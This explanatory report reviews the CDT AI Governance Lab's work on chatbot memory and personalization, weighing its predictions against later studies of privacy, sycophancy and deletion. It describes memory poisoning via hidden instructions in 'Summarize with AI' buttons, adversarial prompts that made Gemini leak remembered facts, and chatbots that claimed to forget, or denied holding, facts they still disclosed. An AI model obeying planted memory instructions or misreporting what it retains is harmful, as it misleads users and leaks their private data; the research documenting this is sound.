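# The CDT AI Governance Lab's work on personalization and memory in AI systems

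## What did the lab publish, and how does a chatbot come to know its user?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan US nonprofit that has worked on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology since 1994. In 2023 it opened an AI Governance Lab to develop and promote best practices, according to CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). The lab's funders include the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*. Its founding director, Miranda Bogen, had worked on AI policy at Meta, where she led large-scale efforts to measure and reduce bias in the company's products, according to ITIF's profile *Miranda Bogen*. At the launch she told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that she wanted to move the debate over AI regulation from high-level concepts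 to practical detail. By August 2026 she was CDT's chief technologist, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Her two co-authors on personalization, Princess Sampson and Ruchika Joshi, were both fellows at the lab. In CDT's newsletter *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025), Joshi said she had spent about eight years working on data, technology and society.

The work began in May 2025 with a brief, *It’s (Getting) Personal*, by Sampson and Bogen (2025), which explains how developers fit chatbots to individual people and raises policy questions about the practice. In July 2025, Rising Tide, the newsletter of AI policy researcher Helen Toner, published Bogen's essay *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, which urged people who work on AI safety to treat personalization as a subject of its own. In December 2025, Bogen and Joshi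 published "A Roadmap for Responsible Approaches to AI Memory". According to George Washington University's announcement of a webinar, *Personalization vs. Privacy* (2026), they argue that decisions made now will determine whether memory strengthens trust and user control or entrenches privacy problems. In January 2026, the two made their case to a general audience in an MIT Technology Review opinion article, "What AI 'remembers' about you is privacy's next frontier". CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter* (2026) presented the article alongside "Risky Business", a new CDT paper on how AI companies' need for revenue encourages them to collect data and hold users' attention.

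### A fixed model and the text around it

Sampson and Bogen define personalization as changing a system based on information about individual users or groups of users. The changes can affect a product's content, interface or functions.

Developers build chatbots on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and nothing a user types changes them. The model computes each answer from those parameters and the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account when it produces that answer. So when a chatbot seems to know somebody, it is usually because software around the model has put information about that person into the window.

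The brief describes four families of personalization techniques: model context, long-term memory, static settings and model modification. Only the last changes the model itself. To illustrate the simplest technique, Sampson and Bogen imagine a user who asks a chatbot about local restaurants and mentions that she lives in Wicker Park, in Chicago. They don't extend the example to the other techniques, but the same fact could shape the chatbot's answers through any of them.

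### Model context

In the brief's own version she types the neighborhood into her prompt. The fact sits in the text of that one conversation, in plain view, and the answer lists restaurants in or near Wicker Park. If she opens a new session the next day and asks where to eat, the model receives a question with no neighborhood in it. (The company may still keep the log, for debugging or for training later models, but that does not help her find dinner.)

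Suppose she stays in the same conversation and adds, "And for brunch?" The model has retained nothing from the first exchange, so the chatbot's software sends it the earlier messages along with the new one. In a long conversation, the software may instead send a summary or a few key facts, such as names and dates. Sampson and Bogen compare this short-term history to sticky notes, which are quick to use and easy to overload. She can scroll up to reread her messages, but she can't see any summary. This history normally doesn't carry over to a new session.

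Even within the session, how long "Wicker Park" stays available to the chatbot depends on the size of the window. If the window is short, the detail drops out after a few exchanges. This limit mattered much less by early 2026, when Project Liberty, a group that campaigns for people's control over their data, reported windows of 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 2 million for Google Gemini.

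The third way to use the window is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software automatically adds to every conversation. A developer may write one set for everybody, and many companies also give users a box for their own text about tone, style or circumstances. Anthropic's Claude has a box for preferences, and ChatGPT has one for "custom instructions". If the Wicker Park user writes her neighborhood there once, it goes into the window at the start of each new conversation. The company stores the text with her account, and she can read and change it, though she does not normally see the developer's instructions. Amazon built a similar shopping tool that lets customers describe their interests in ordinary sentences and keeps searching for products that match.

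### Long-term memory

Engineers use "memory" to mean several things. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for people who build AI agents, covers conversation history, instruction files, searchable documents and saved workflows under the term. In the lab's work, it means information about a user that a company stores outside the model and supplies to the model in later conversations, an arrangement Sampson and Bogen compare to a filing cabinet.

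In the simplest form of memory, the software keeps the transcript, writes a summary of it, or extracts a single fact, such as "lives in Wicker Park, Chicago", during or after a conversation. It saves the result to the user's account. When she returns two weeks later and asks where to have dinner, the software adds the saved fact to the context window with her question. The model receives the neighborhood as text, just as it did when she typed it. She may have asked the chatbot to remember the fact, or the system may have picked it out by itself. Some products let users view a list of their saved memories and delete entries. A saved memory is separate from the chat it came from, so deleting one can leave the other in place.

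A large store will not fit into the window, or would fill it with irrelevant text, so the software has to select what to include. Retrieval means looking up stored text relevant to a question and giving it to the model along with the question. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation and the store a knowledge base. The store might hold a shopper's past purchases, a company's internal documents or summaries of old chats. Many systems select by meaning rather than by keyword. They convert each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, then do the same with the question and fetch the closest passages. A question about "dinner near home" can bring up an old chat about moving to Wicker Park, even if the two have no words in common. The store persists between sessions. The user can often open the underlying documents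 or chats, but she cannot tell which of them the system fetched unless it shows her.

User modeling predicts a person's traits or preferences from patterns in their behavior, much as advertising and recommendation systems do. If she keeps asking about cafés on the same few streets, a system could predict that she lives nearby, even if she has never mentioned the neighborhood, and might go on to predict her income or her taste in food. Other AI models typically make these predictions. They compare users with one another and compress the result into a long string of numbers, which the software stores and supplies to the foundation model alongside her prompts. This profile persists across sessions and is the hardest kind of stored information for her to inspect, because no one specifies which features the compression selects. Sampson and Bogen point out that it can be difficult even to work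 out which characteristics such a profile has captured, let alone show them to the user or give her control over them.

### Static settings and model modification

Static settings are the account details that a user fills in on a form: language, location, date of birth, sex or gender, and topics of interest. The company stores them with the account, and they stay the same from session to session. The user can usually see them, since she entered most of them herself. They are imprecise, so a location field might place her in Chicago without narrowing it to Wicker Park. Software can add these details to her prompts or apply them outside the model, for instance by filtering answers by age. Workplace systems also use settings to control access to data, so that an assistant can look up employee records only for members of the HR team.

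Model modification changes the model's parameters. The main method is fine-tuning, in which a developer collects examples of the desired behavior and trains the model further on them until its output resembles the examples. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on the Wicker Park user's past conversations. That copy might then favor restaurants in her neighborhood even with nothing about her in the context window. The information would persist in every session that ran on the copy, but it would be spread across the parameters, with no entry for her to read or delete. Sampson and Bogen consider this kind of individual fine-tuning conceivable, either on a company's servers or on the user's own phone. In practice, they found fine-tuning for groups and fields, such as a firm that wants its brand guidelines followed or a hospital that needs specialist vocabulary.

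### Who starts it, and where the data come from

Two distinctions in the brief apply to all four families. Personalization can be user-initiated or platform-initiated, and it can draw on data the user gave or data the system inferred. If the Wicker Park user writes her neighborhood into her custom instructions, she has initiated the personalization and supplied the data herself. If the system infers her neighborhood from the streets she asks about and adjusts its answers unasked, the platform has initiated it using a guess about where she lives.

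Many cases are mixed. A chatbot may save, without being asked, a sentence that a user typed for some other reason. Or she may turn on a feature like the one Google was testing in 2025, which let Gemini draw on a user's search history. She chooses to give the system access to her searches, but it infers what they reveal about her. Sampson and Bogen add that users can be more or less aware of any of this. Their awareness matters because a person can correct an address she remembers giving far more easily than a prediction she has never seen.

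### How the main assistants work in late 2026

ChatGPT has moved toward platform-initiated memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes three stages. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, depended on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, a month before the lab's brief, OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that reviews past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. OpenAI concedes that this version could not work alone and only supplemented the saved list. On June 4, 2026, the company began rolling out a stronger version, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026). This version maintains a continually updated summary, and the old list remains as a "legacy" option for some users.

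One of OpenAI's demonstrations is similar to the Wicker Park case. A user who has returned from Singapore asks for take-out that is still open tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore. With the new system, it starts from the user's home area in California, because the background process revised the entry about the trip after its dates passed.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late October 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It looks for this material only when it seems likely to improve the answer. It can also use remembered details to word a web search. In OpenAI's example, location or diet helps refine a restaurant search, so the Wicker Park user no longer has to say where she lives.

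Other companies have built variants. Google's Personal Intelligence keeps selected data across sessions and carries it between email, search and the chatbot, according to Project Liberty. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude tools for searching a user's old conversations by topic or date, and began adding an automatic summary of preferences. Axios found that Meta claims the right to use conversations with its assistant to personalize content and advertising across its services, except for ads based on certain sensitive subjects. Apple processes what it can on the user's device, which limits how much history it can retain and use.

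Context techniques and long-term memory with retrieval are therefore standard. User modeling is harder to classify. Dreaming records preferences without being asked, which fits the brief's definition of user modeling, but users can read at least part of the result as an ordinary summary, whereas Sampson and Bogen mostly had strings of numbers in mind. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on. Fine-tuning for a single person does not appear among the sources of ChatGPT's memory, and Bogen had left it out of the short list of techniques in her July 2025 essay. OpenAI may train later models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns that setting off, but this training changes the model for everyone instead of tailoring it to that user.

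Chatbot memory can now include more than conversations. In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI announced Computer History, an opt-in log that ChatGPT can keep of the user's activity across apps and websites. If the user turns it on, a few evenings on an apartment-rental site could be enough to add Wicker Park to the log.

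## What risks did the lab identify, and does later evidence bear them out?

In May 2025, Sampson and Bogen drew four implications from personalization. The first was that developers will want increasingly sensitive information. They expected this to include what people do on their screens, more than a year before OpenAI announced Computer History. They also argued that methods for keeping AI systems from learning things they shouldn't are underdeveloped, that the search for revenue will encourage data collection, and that personalization will "almost certainly" reinforce stereotypes and lead to discrimination. In her July essay, Bogen added that safety tests of the model alone miss risks that arise when it has a user's data.

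In the brief, Sampson and Bogen argued from hypothetical users and the history of online platforms, and did not measure these risks. Bogen, who had studied social media and targeted advertising for nearly a decade, centered her essay on the comparison with social media. Companies promoted personalized feeds as "relevant" and "helpful" too, she wrote, and the results included video recommendations that led people toward more extreme ideas and housing ads that never reached some groups. She thinks memory in chatbots could have a larger effect, because it draws on conversations about everything from work to therapy and agents may act on it. The comparison is a good reason to look for the same harms in chatbots, but it doesn't show how common they are.

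### Privacy

The prediction about demand for data has held up well. In January 2026, Joshi and Bogen opened an MIT Technology Review article about memory with the example of Google's Personal Intelligence, which draws on photos and YouTube histories as well as email and search.

The lab's other privacy concerns are harder to check. One is that information shared in one context will be used in another. A person might tell a chatbot about a health condition to ask about symptoms, and not want the company to use it for advertising or for answers on other subjects. Bogen imagines someone who uses one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting, and asks what would stop it from using all of that when that person wants career advice or has an agent negotiate with a life insurer. A second concern is that sensitive information is harder to filter from conversation than from a database.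 A developer can fairly easily block a database field labeled "health", but ordinary conversation has no labels, so software must first recognize the sensitive parts.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on what a chatbot actually stores. The researchers analyzed the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users from the research platform Prolific. The users had requested their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. The logs show each time ChatGPT saved a memory, and they contain 2,050 such entries from 65 of the 80 users.

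According to the paper, ChatGPT created 96% of these memories on its own. This figure comes from searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "note that", which appeared in only 84 cases. The search would miss requests worded differently, so the true share is probably a little lower, but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding substantially.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the contents of the memories. It marked 28% as containing personal data as defined by the GDPR, most often a name. It marked 52% as containing psychological information, though much of this is not very intimate. Nearly three quarters of those entries record a desire, a category that includes any preference or goal, and one of the paper's examples is a user's remark that their hair looked like a basket of bananas. Others are more revealing, such as a fear of failure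 in career decisions.

The finding that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said is based on shared wording. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. In a separate check, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing something in the history and 9% as having weak support or none. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana.

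The most useful result for the lab's argument is about sensitive information, which OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT is trained not to store unless the user asks. In a workshop version of the paper, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) report that 151 memories fell into the GDPR's special categories, such as health, sexual orientation and ethnicity, and that 35 of the 65 users had at least one. The researchers detected only 84 requests to store information in the entire dataset, so at least 67 of the 151 memories were stored without one. The labels are rough (GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about three quarters of the time on a sample of 100), but these numbers are too high for a filter that works well.

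The sample is small, mostly male, and almost entirely from the United States and Europe, and it covers only ChatGPT's older saved-memory list. More importantly, the logs record what ChatGPT stored but not how it used those memories, so they can't show whether a remembered illness ever affected an answer about something else. Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is quoted on the center's page *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* explaining why users would struggle to notice. In his example, which is also hypothetical, someone mentions money worries in passing, and weeks later the chatbot steers them toward higher-paying jobs instead of jobs that suit them, without indicating which memory it used.

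### Manipulation

Sampson and Bogen argue that chatbot companies have reason to collect personal data even when their users pay for subscriptions. The companies still have to keep subscribers from month to month, and one way is to tailor the product so closely to each person that, in extreme cases, it becomes addictive. Bogen adds that language models work in similar ways, so users can easily switch when a competitor releases a better one. An assistant that has accumulated a user's history is harder to leave, and she thinks companies probably gather data partly for that reason.

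CDT developed the argument about revenue in "Risky Business". According to a post by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), the paper examines how the market strategies and corporate structures of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI affect their decisions on product features, safety and data collection. In its newsletter, CDT tied advertising in particular to the pressure to collect data and hold users' attention. CDT followed this in 2026 with *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a classification of manipulative design by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, to which Bogen contributed.

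In the brief, Sampson and Bogen expected companies to look for advertising formats that don't interrupt the conversation. A brand might pay to have the assistant recommend it more often, or to appear in generated images when users hadn't asked for it. An agent might earn a commission for shopping at a particular store. They also saw a problem with the usual distinction between contextual advertising, which matches an ad to the page, and behavioral advertising, which matches it to a person's record. If the chatbot has used that record to write its answer, an ad matched to the answer is also tailored to the person.

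Meta claims the right to use chats to personalize ads. This links conversations to advertising, but it only partly bears out the risk that companies will sell placement within answers.

The closest match to the predicted paid recommendations came from outside the AI companies. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described what they called AI memory poisoning, as the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Businesses had placed hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the user's assistant to remember the business as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers found more than fifty such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Sampson and Bogen had expected brands to pay AI companies for this kind of influence, but these businesses tried to get it without paying. The count covers only attempts, not how many users' assistants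 stored the instruction or acted on it. Still, the prompts are evidence that real businesses have tried to exploit memory, whereas most of the lab's case rests on incentives.

Bogen goes further and writes that personalization will "certainly" amplify the risk of persuasion. Neither she nor the brief offers a measurement of whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it knows more about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier step, whether a model slants its explanations of politics toward the user's views. In the experiment, 38 US college students used a study chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, then rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Models wrote some of the explanations with access to the student's chat history and some without it.

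Access to the history alone made no significant difference. But when a model had accurately inferred the student's politics, its explanations moved toward the student's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The experiment covered only two models, and the researchers did not test whether such explanations change beliefs. The result is closer to the risk described in the brief, that people will receive only the information they prefer, than to the risk of persuasion.

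### Sycophancy

Researchers have studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, much more closely than other effects of memory. The lab did not name it in either of the 2025 texts discussed so far. Sampson and Bogen wrote about addictive products and practices that exploit a person's circumstances, and Bogen wrote about persuasion and deception. Helen Toner's introduction to Bogen's essay does mention chatbots driving users to psychosis, but those are Toner's words. The experiments below therefore test a related risk, and they bear on the lab's work because they show how much stored information can change a model's answers.

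*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models disregard old memories when they should. It defines the relevant risk as a model deferring to a belief or trait in the user's stored memories when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer.

Jain and colleagues looked for something similar in personal advice. They had five models respond to each of ten stories from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, and again with a short memory profile that the researchers had distilled from a student's real chats.

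| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |

For the three models that changed, the full chats had a much smaller effect (2 to 12 points) than the profile. The researchers suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, matters more than the facts about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after long synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, so part of the apparent effect of personal information may come from having more text in the context window.

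A larger experiment at Meta separates these possibilities better. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users and counted only agreement that was out of place, such as endorsing a false claim. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly, which suggests that the personal content caused the increase. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, and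 its results are not estimates of how often real users get bad answers.

The way software stores a conversation can greatly affect how often a model adopts a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received an earlier conversation in full with models that received only what one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. In each conversation, a synthetic user had voiced a misconception. The researchers counted how often a model gave up an answer it had originally got right and chose the user's wrong one. On moral questions with broad agreement about the right answer, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with a memory system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. On science and medicine the differences were small, and GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% with all three memory systems.

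This is probably because the extraction step saves the user's opinion but drops the assistant's objection to it. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user or pushed back. But when the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Accurate memories helped about as much as false ones hurt. Where the user had been right and the model wrong, stored memories led the model to the correct answer in 72–87% of the moral cases. Memory in these tests amplified whatever the user believed, which is at least as much a reason to improve extraction as an argument against memory.

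In those experiments the researchers supplied the profile or chose the system that wrote it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, instead let personal agents decide what to save. A user made a doubtful claim in one session, and the researchers asked related questions in a new one. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. Some of that gap may come from claims the agents would have accepted anyway, since they chose what to save. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate returned to the level of runs with nothing saved, so the saved note seems to cause much of the reliance on the claim.

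This experiment also comes closest to measuring the lab's concern that information from one context will affect another. A saved claim raised the failure rate by about twenty percentage points even when the later questions were about a different subject. This shows that stored text can affect answers on other subjects, but the text was an opinion or a preferred method rather than a private fact such as a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show that private facts carry over too.

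Developers can evidently reduce the problem a good deal by improving the model. In one of the two agent programs that Mao and colleagues tested, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But memory still makes the problem worse, since a saved note more than doubled the failure rate even in the newer generation.

### Stereotypes and discrimination

The lab expressed the most confidence about discrimination, the risk with the least evidence. Sampson and Bogen give three hypothetical examples. A system that simplifies its language for someone with limited English might also suggest a narrower range of jobs. A tutoring system might steer students from poor neighborhoods toward subjects that lead to worse careers. A system might underestimate the abilities of a disabled user who asks for plain language. In each case, the system adjusts to help the user but also makes an assumption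 that harms them. The mechanism is plausible, and Sampson and Bogen acknowledge that the same adjustments can make services more accessible.

In the workshop version of their paper, Dash and colleagues found that about 10% of the special-category memories concerned sexual orientation and 6% ethnicity. A chatbot that holds such facts could treat people differently because of them, but the logs contain no evidence on whether ChatGPT did.

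Jain and colleagues found no significant difference by gender or political views in how much a user's background changed the models' agreement. They note that an earlier study by Myra Cheng and colleagues found less of this kind of agreement when the person seeking advice was male. Neither result settles much about the lab's prediction. The Jain study had 38 students, so it was likely to detect only a large difference, and flattery is a different outcome from being shown worse jobs.

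A direct test would hold the request and the person's qualifications fixed, change only a remembered trait such as native language or disability, and compare the careers or courses the system recommends. The swapped profiles in Meta's sycophancy experiment show that this is practical. Without such results, "almost certainly" is defensible only in the weak sense that, with so many users, some will meet a stereotype. It doesn't establish how often this happens or whether memory makes it more common.

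### Testing the model without the user

Bogen's argument about evaluation has the strongest support. Testers typically evaluate a foundation model alone, or at most together with its tools. She argues that this is inadequate for personalized systems, because the risk comes from the interaction between the model and what it has accumulated about a person. She did not test this argument with an experiment.

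In the advice experiment by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to be the least sycophantic of the five models when it had no background on the user. Adding the estimated effect of a memory profile raises its sycophancy rate to roughly 75%, well above that of GPT-5.1, which had started out worse. Anyone choosing between the two from a standard test would therefore have picked the more sycophantic model for users with memory turned on. The researchers conclude that evaluations without context may significantly underestimate the risk of sycophancy.

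Even when a model is tested with memory, the results may not apply to a different product. Mao and colleagues ran every model in two agent programs, which manage notes differently, and neither program was safer for every model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs in the first program and 20.7% in the second, while MiniMax-M2.7's failure rate rose from 37.5% to 76.2%.

Tests of the bare model can still be useful. Claude 4.6 Opus's results barely changed in Meta's experiment, so testing the bare model would have given nearly the right answer for that model and that measure. But a tester can only learn this by running the other test as well.

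Bogen also predicted that outsiders would struggle to run it. Researchers already had trouble getting data from social media companies, she wrote, and in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several people who were studying its personalized ads. Conversations with a chatbot are even more private. Later researchers had to work around the same obstacle. Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because AI companies don't offer their chatbots' memory features through the interface researchers use to run models. Dash and colleagues obtained real ChatGPT memories only because 80 people used their legal right to request their data and then donated it.

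## What did the lab ask developers to do, and have they done it?

In 2025 the lab tested the controls that let people delete what an AI system remembers about them. Bogen reported in her July essay that these controls behaved unpredictably. Sometimes a system deleted a memory on request. At other times it indicated that the memory was gone, but the testers found through further questioning that it still had the fact and was not disclosing it.

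Successfully deleting a memory may still leave the fact in the original chat, so Bogen warns that users may have to delete the memory, check that it is gone, and then delete the conversation too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user who removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's "Saved memories" list and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat history. In an example with Gemini, a user deleted the individual messages that mentioned Paris, but the rest of the conversation still indirectly revealed the information.

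xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, took a different approach. Its system prompt instructed the model to "NEVER confirm to the user" that it had changed or forgotten a memory, or that it wouldn't save one. Bogen calls this a band-aid over the underlying problem, which is that developers find it hard to make an AI system forget reliably. The instruction doesn't prove that Grok's deletions failed. It does suggest that xAI didn't trust the model to report on them correctly. Silence is arguably better than a false confirmation, but it leaves the user without an answer.

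The lab's test is weak evidence by itself. Neither the essay nor the brief describes the procedure or gives any counts, so readers can't tell how often deletion failed, or whether the testers asked about the deleted fact in a new conversation. One reader commented under the essay that they had tried to reproduce the result with ChatGPT and couldn't. One failed attempt doesn't refute a finding that the behavior is unpredictable, and without the lab's procedure we can't tell whether the reader ran the same test.

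Asking the chatbot doesn't settle the matter either. Software outside the model carries out the deletion, and the model may have no information about whether it succeeded. "I've forgotten that" is a natural reply whether or not the deletion worked. Ramesh (2026) notes in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* that an assistant can stop repeating a fact without removing it from memory. If the chatbot says it still remembers only after the user insists, that is weak evidence too, since the model may be agreeing with the user or may find the fact earlier in the same chat. It is much stronger evidence if the chatbot produces a specific fact in a new conversation after the user has deleted every record of it.

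### A larger deletion test

For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) ran a test of this kind in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts, and chose unusual details so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They gave the facts to accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The facts came up during ordinary tasks in some accounts, while in others the user pasted in a text that contained them along with cues such as "remember".

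The researchers asked about each fact by name, first after deleting the chats but keeping the memories, and again after deleting both and waiting 48 hours. The table shows the share of answers that disclosed the fact.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memories kept | Ordinary chats, all deleted | Pasted text, memories kept | Pasted text, all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
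| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Replika still disclosed facts in 13.4% and 17.8% of answers after full deletion. ChatGPT's disclosures included a history of ulcerative colitis and drug use. Deletion made almost no difference for one set of Copilot accounts but removed nearly everything for the other, which fits Bogen's word "unpredictably."

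The audit also shows that a chatbot's denial is weak evidence that it lacks a piece of information. Gemini disclosed nothing from ordinary chats when the researchers asked directly, but it disclosed a fact in 2.9% of answers to indirect or urgent prompts. In a test with the memories still in place, Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked for it, then revealed it when prompted differently.

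The study covers only two invented people and free accounts, and it can't show where the remaining facts were stored. Some companies may also need longer than 48 hours to finish a deletion. Even so, the study supports the lab's claim far better than the lab's own test does.

### Structure, purpose and provenance

The lab developed its recommendations over several texts. In May 2025, Sampson and Bogen wanted controls that support purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not use data for a purpose other than the one it was given for. CDT's *December U.S. Newsletter* presents the roadmap as an initial guide to AI memory that better respects privacy, with an architecture that lets users see and control more of what a system retains. In their January 2026 article, Joshi and Bogen made specific requests of developers, beginning with how a system organizes its memories.

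Joshi and Bogen argue that a system should at least be able to distinguish between specific memories, related memories and categories. Specific memories are single facts. In their example, one is that a user likes chocolate, and another is that the user has asked about GLP-1s, a class of drugs that doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss. A related memory connects facts, such as that the user manages diabetes and therefore avoids chocolate. Categories, such as health or work, group memories so that a developer can set rules for the whole group.

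Suppose this user asks for a dessert recipe. An assistant that retrieves only "likes chocolate" may well suggest a chocolate cake, while one that also retrieves the related memory would suggest something more suitable. If she then asks for help with a job application, a rule for the health category should keep her diabetes out of the answer. But "avoids chocolate" looks like an ordinary food preference, and if the software files it under food, it can appear in answers where the rule blocks her diagnosis and still hint at it.

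The software also needs to record each memory's provenance, meaning where, when and in what context it originated. The memory "manages diabetes" may come from something she said, or the system may have guessed it from her question about GLP-1s, which she could have asked because she wanted to lose weight or because her father takes them. The Berkman Klein Center warns that a chatbot may keep giving advice based on information that is out of date or was never about the user. A date and a source would help software catch both errors. They would also let it find the memories that came from a chat when the user deletes it. Tracing whether a memory influenced a particular answer is harder, because the model combines it with everything else in the context window.

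Joshi and Bogen prefer storing memories in structured databases to training them into a model's weights. A developer can divide a database into sections, show users their entries and delete individual entries. Removing information from the weights is much harder. Jarin and colleagues cite draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warns that erasing a person's data may require retraining or deleting the model.

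The preference has drawbacks. Joshi and Bogen acknowledge that memories stored in a model's weights might produce answers that are more personal and better suited to the context. Databases of short facts also lose information, as the experiments on stored misconceptions showed.

Separate records don't guarantee complete deletion either. Ramesh built a memory for Google's Gemma 3 model that tracks which stored numbers came from which exchange, so the software can exclude any one exchange on request. The model then revealed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh told it to forget them. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. The exchange may have influenced later entries before it was removed.

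Current products do part of this. Claude keeps separate memories for separate projects, which are workspaces for related chats, and OpenAI says it keeps information shared in ChatGPT Health apart from other chats. Joshi and Bogen consider these useful starts but too blunt. Both features separate information by where the user typed it, so they do little for someone who mentions an illness while asking for help with an email. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT stored 91% of the health facts that came up in ordinary chats, without being asked to. Users also largely have to trust the company to keep the information separate because, as CDT pointed out in January 2026, AI health tools typically fall outside HIPAA, the US medical privacy law.

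Purpose limitation failed in an experiment with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send emails by itself. Jarin and colleagues used prompts designed to make it include remembered facts in messages to another person. Gemini disclosed 71% of the facts at least once, though none of them appeared in the current conversation. They included a miscarriage and the user's rejection by family after coming out as gay. Because the prompts were adversarial, the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in normal use, but it does show that Gemini did not reliably keep remembered facts out of messages to other people.

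The results for pasted text point to a gap in provenance, since the assistants evidently didn't distinguish well between an instruction from the user and the same words in a document. When a text contained cues such as "remember", the share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, from ordinary chats, but half of them from pasted text. The businesses behind the "Summarize with AI" prompts tried to exploit the same weakness.

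### Seeing, editing and deleting

Joshi and Bogen want users to be able to see, edit and delete what a system remembers about them, in a form they can understand. The large assistants offer some version of this. Sampson and Bogen noted in 2025 that people could already ask ChatGPT what it remembered and tell it to change or forget something. They thought conversational controls were promising, but added that developers generally need to do extra engineering to make a system follow such instructions faithfully.

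The main shortcoming now is that the visible list of memories can be incomplete. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the 83 facts in the audit, but ChatGPT revealed about 71% when asked about each fact. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the facts on a memory page, but revealed about 30% and 35% of them, respectively, when asked. Users can't edit entries they can't see, and they are unlikely to ask to have something deleted if they don't know it's there.

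Claude did better on this measure. Its memory page showed about a quarter of the facts, the same share it revealed when asked specific questions, so a reasonably faithful page seems feasible. But when the researchers asked Claude generally what it remembered about the user, it mentioned only 6% of the facts. Claude users therefore learn much more from the page than from asking a general question.

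### Defaults

These controls help only the people who use them. Sampson and Bogen argue against assuming that users can make informed choices across the dozens or hundreds of digital services they may use. Joshi and Bogen therefore want developers to take on more of the responsibility and set strong defaults that protect people who never open the settings.

Companies have followed this request least. Jarin and colleagues list seven assistants with long-term memory: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Replika and Mistral's assistant. Only Mistral leaves memory off until the user turns it on.

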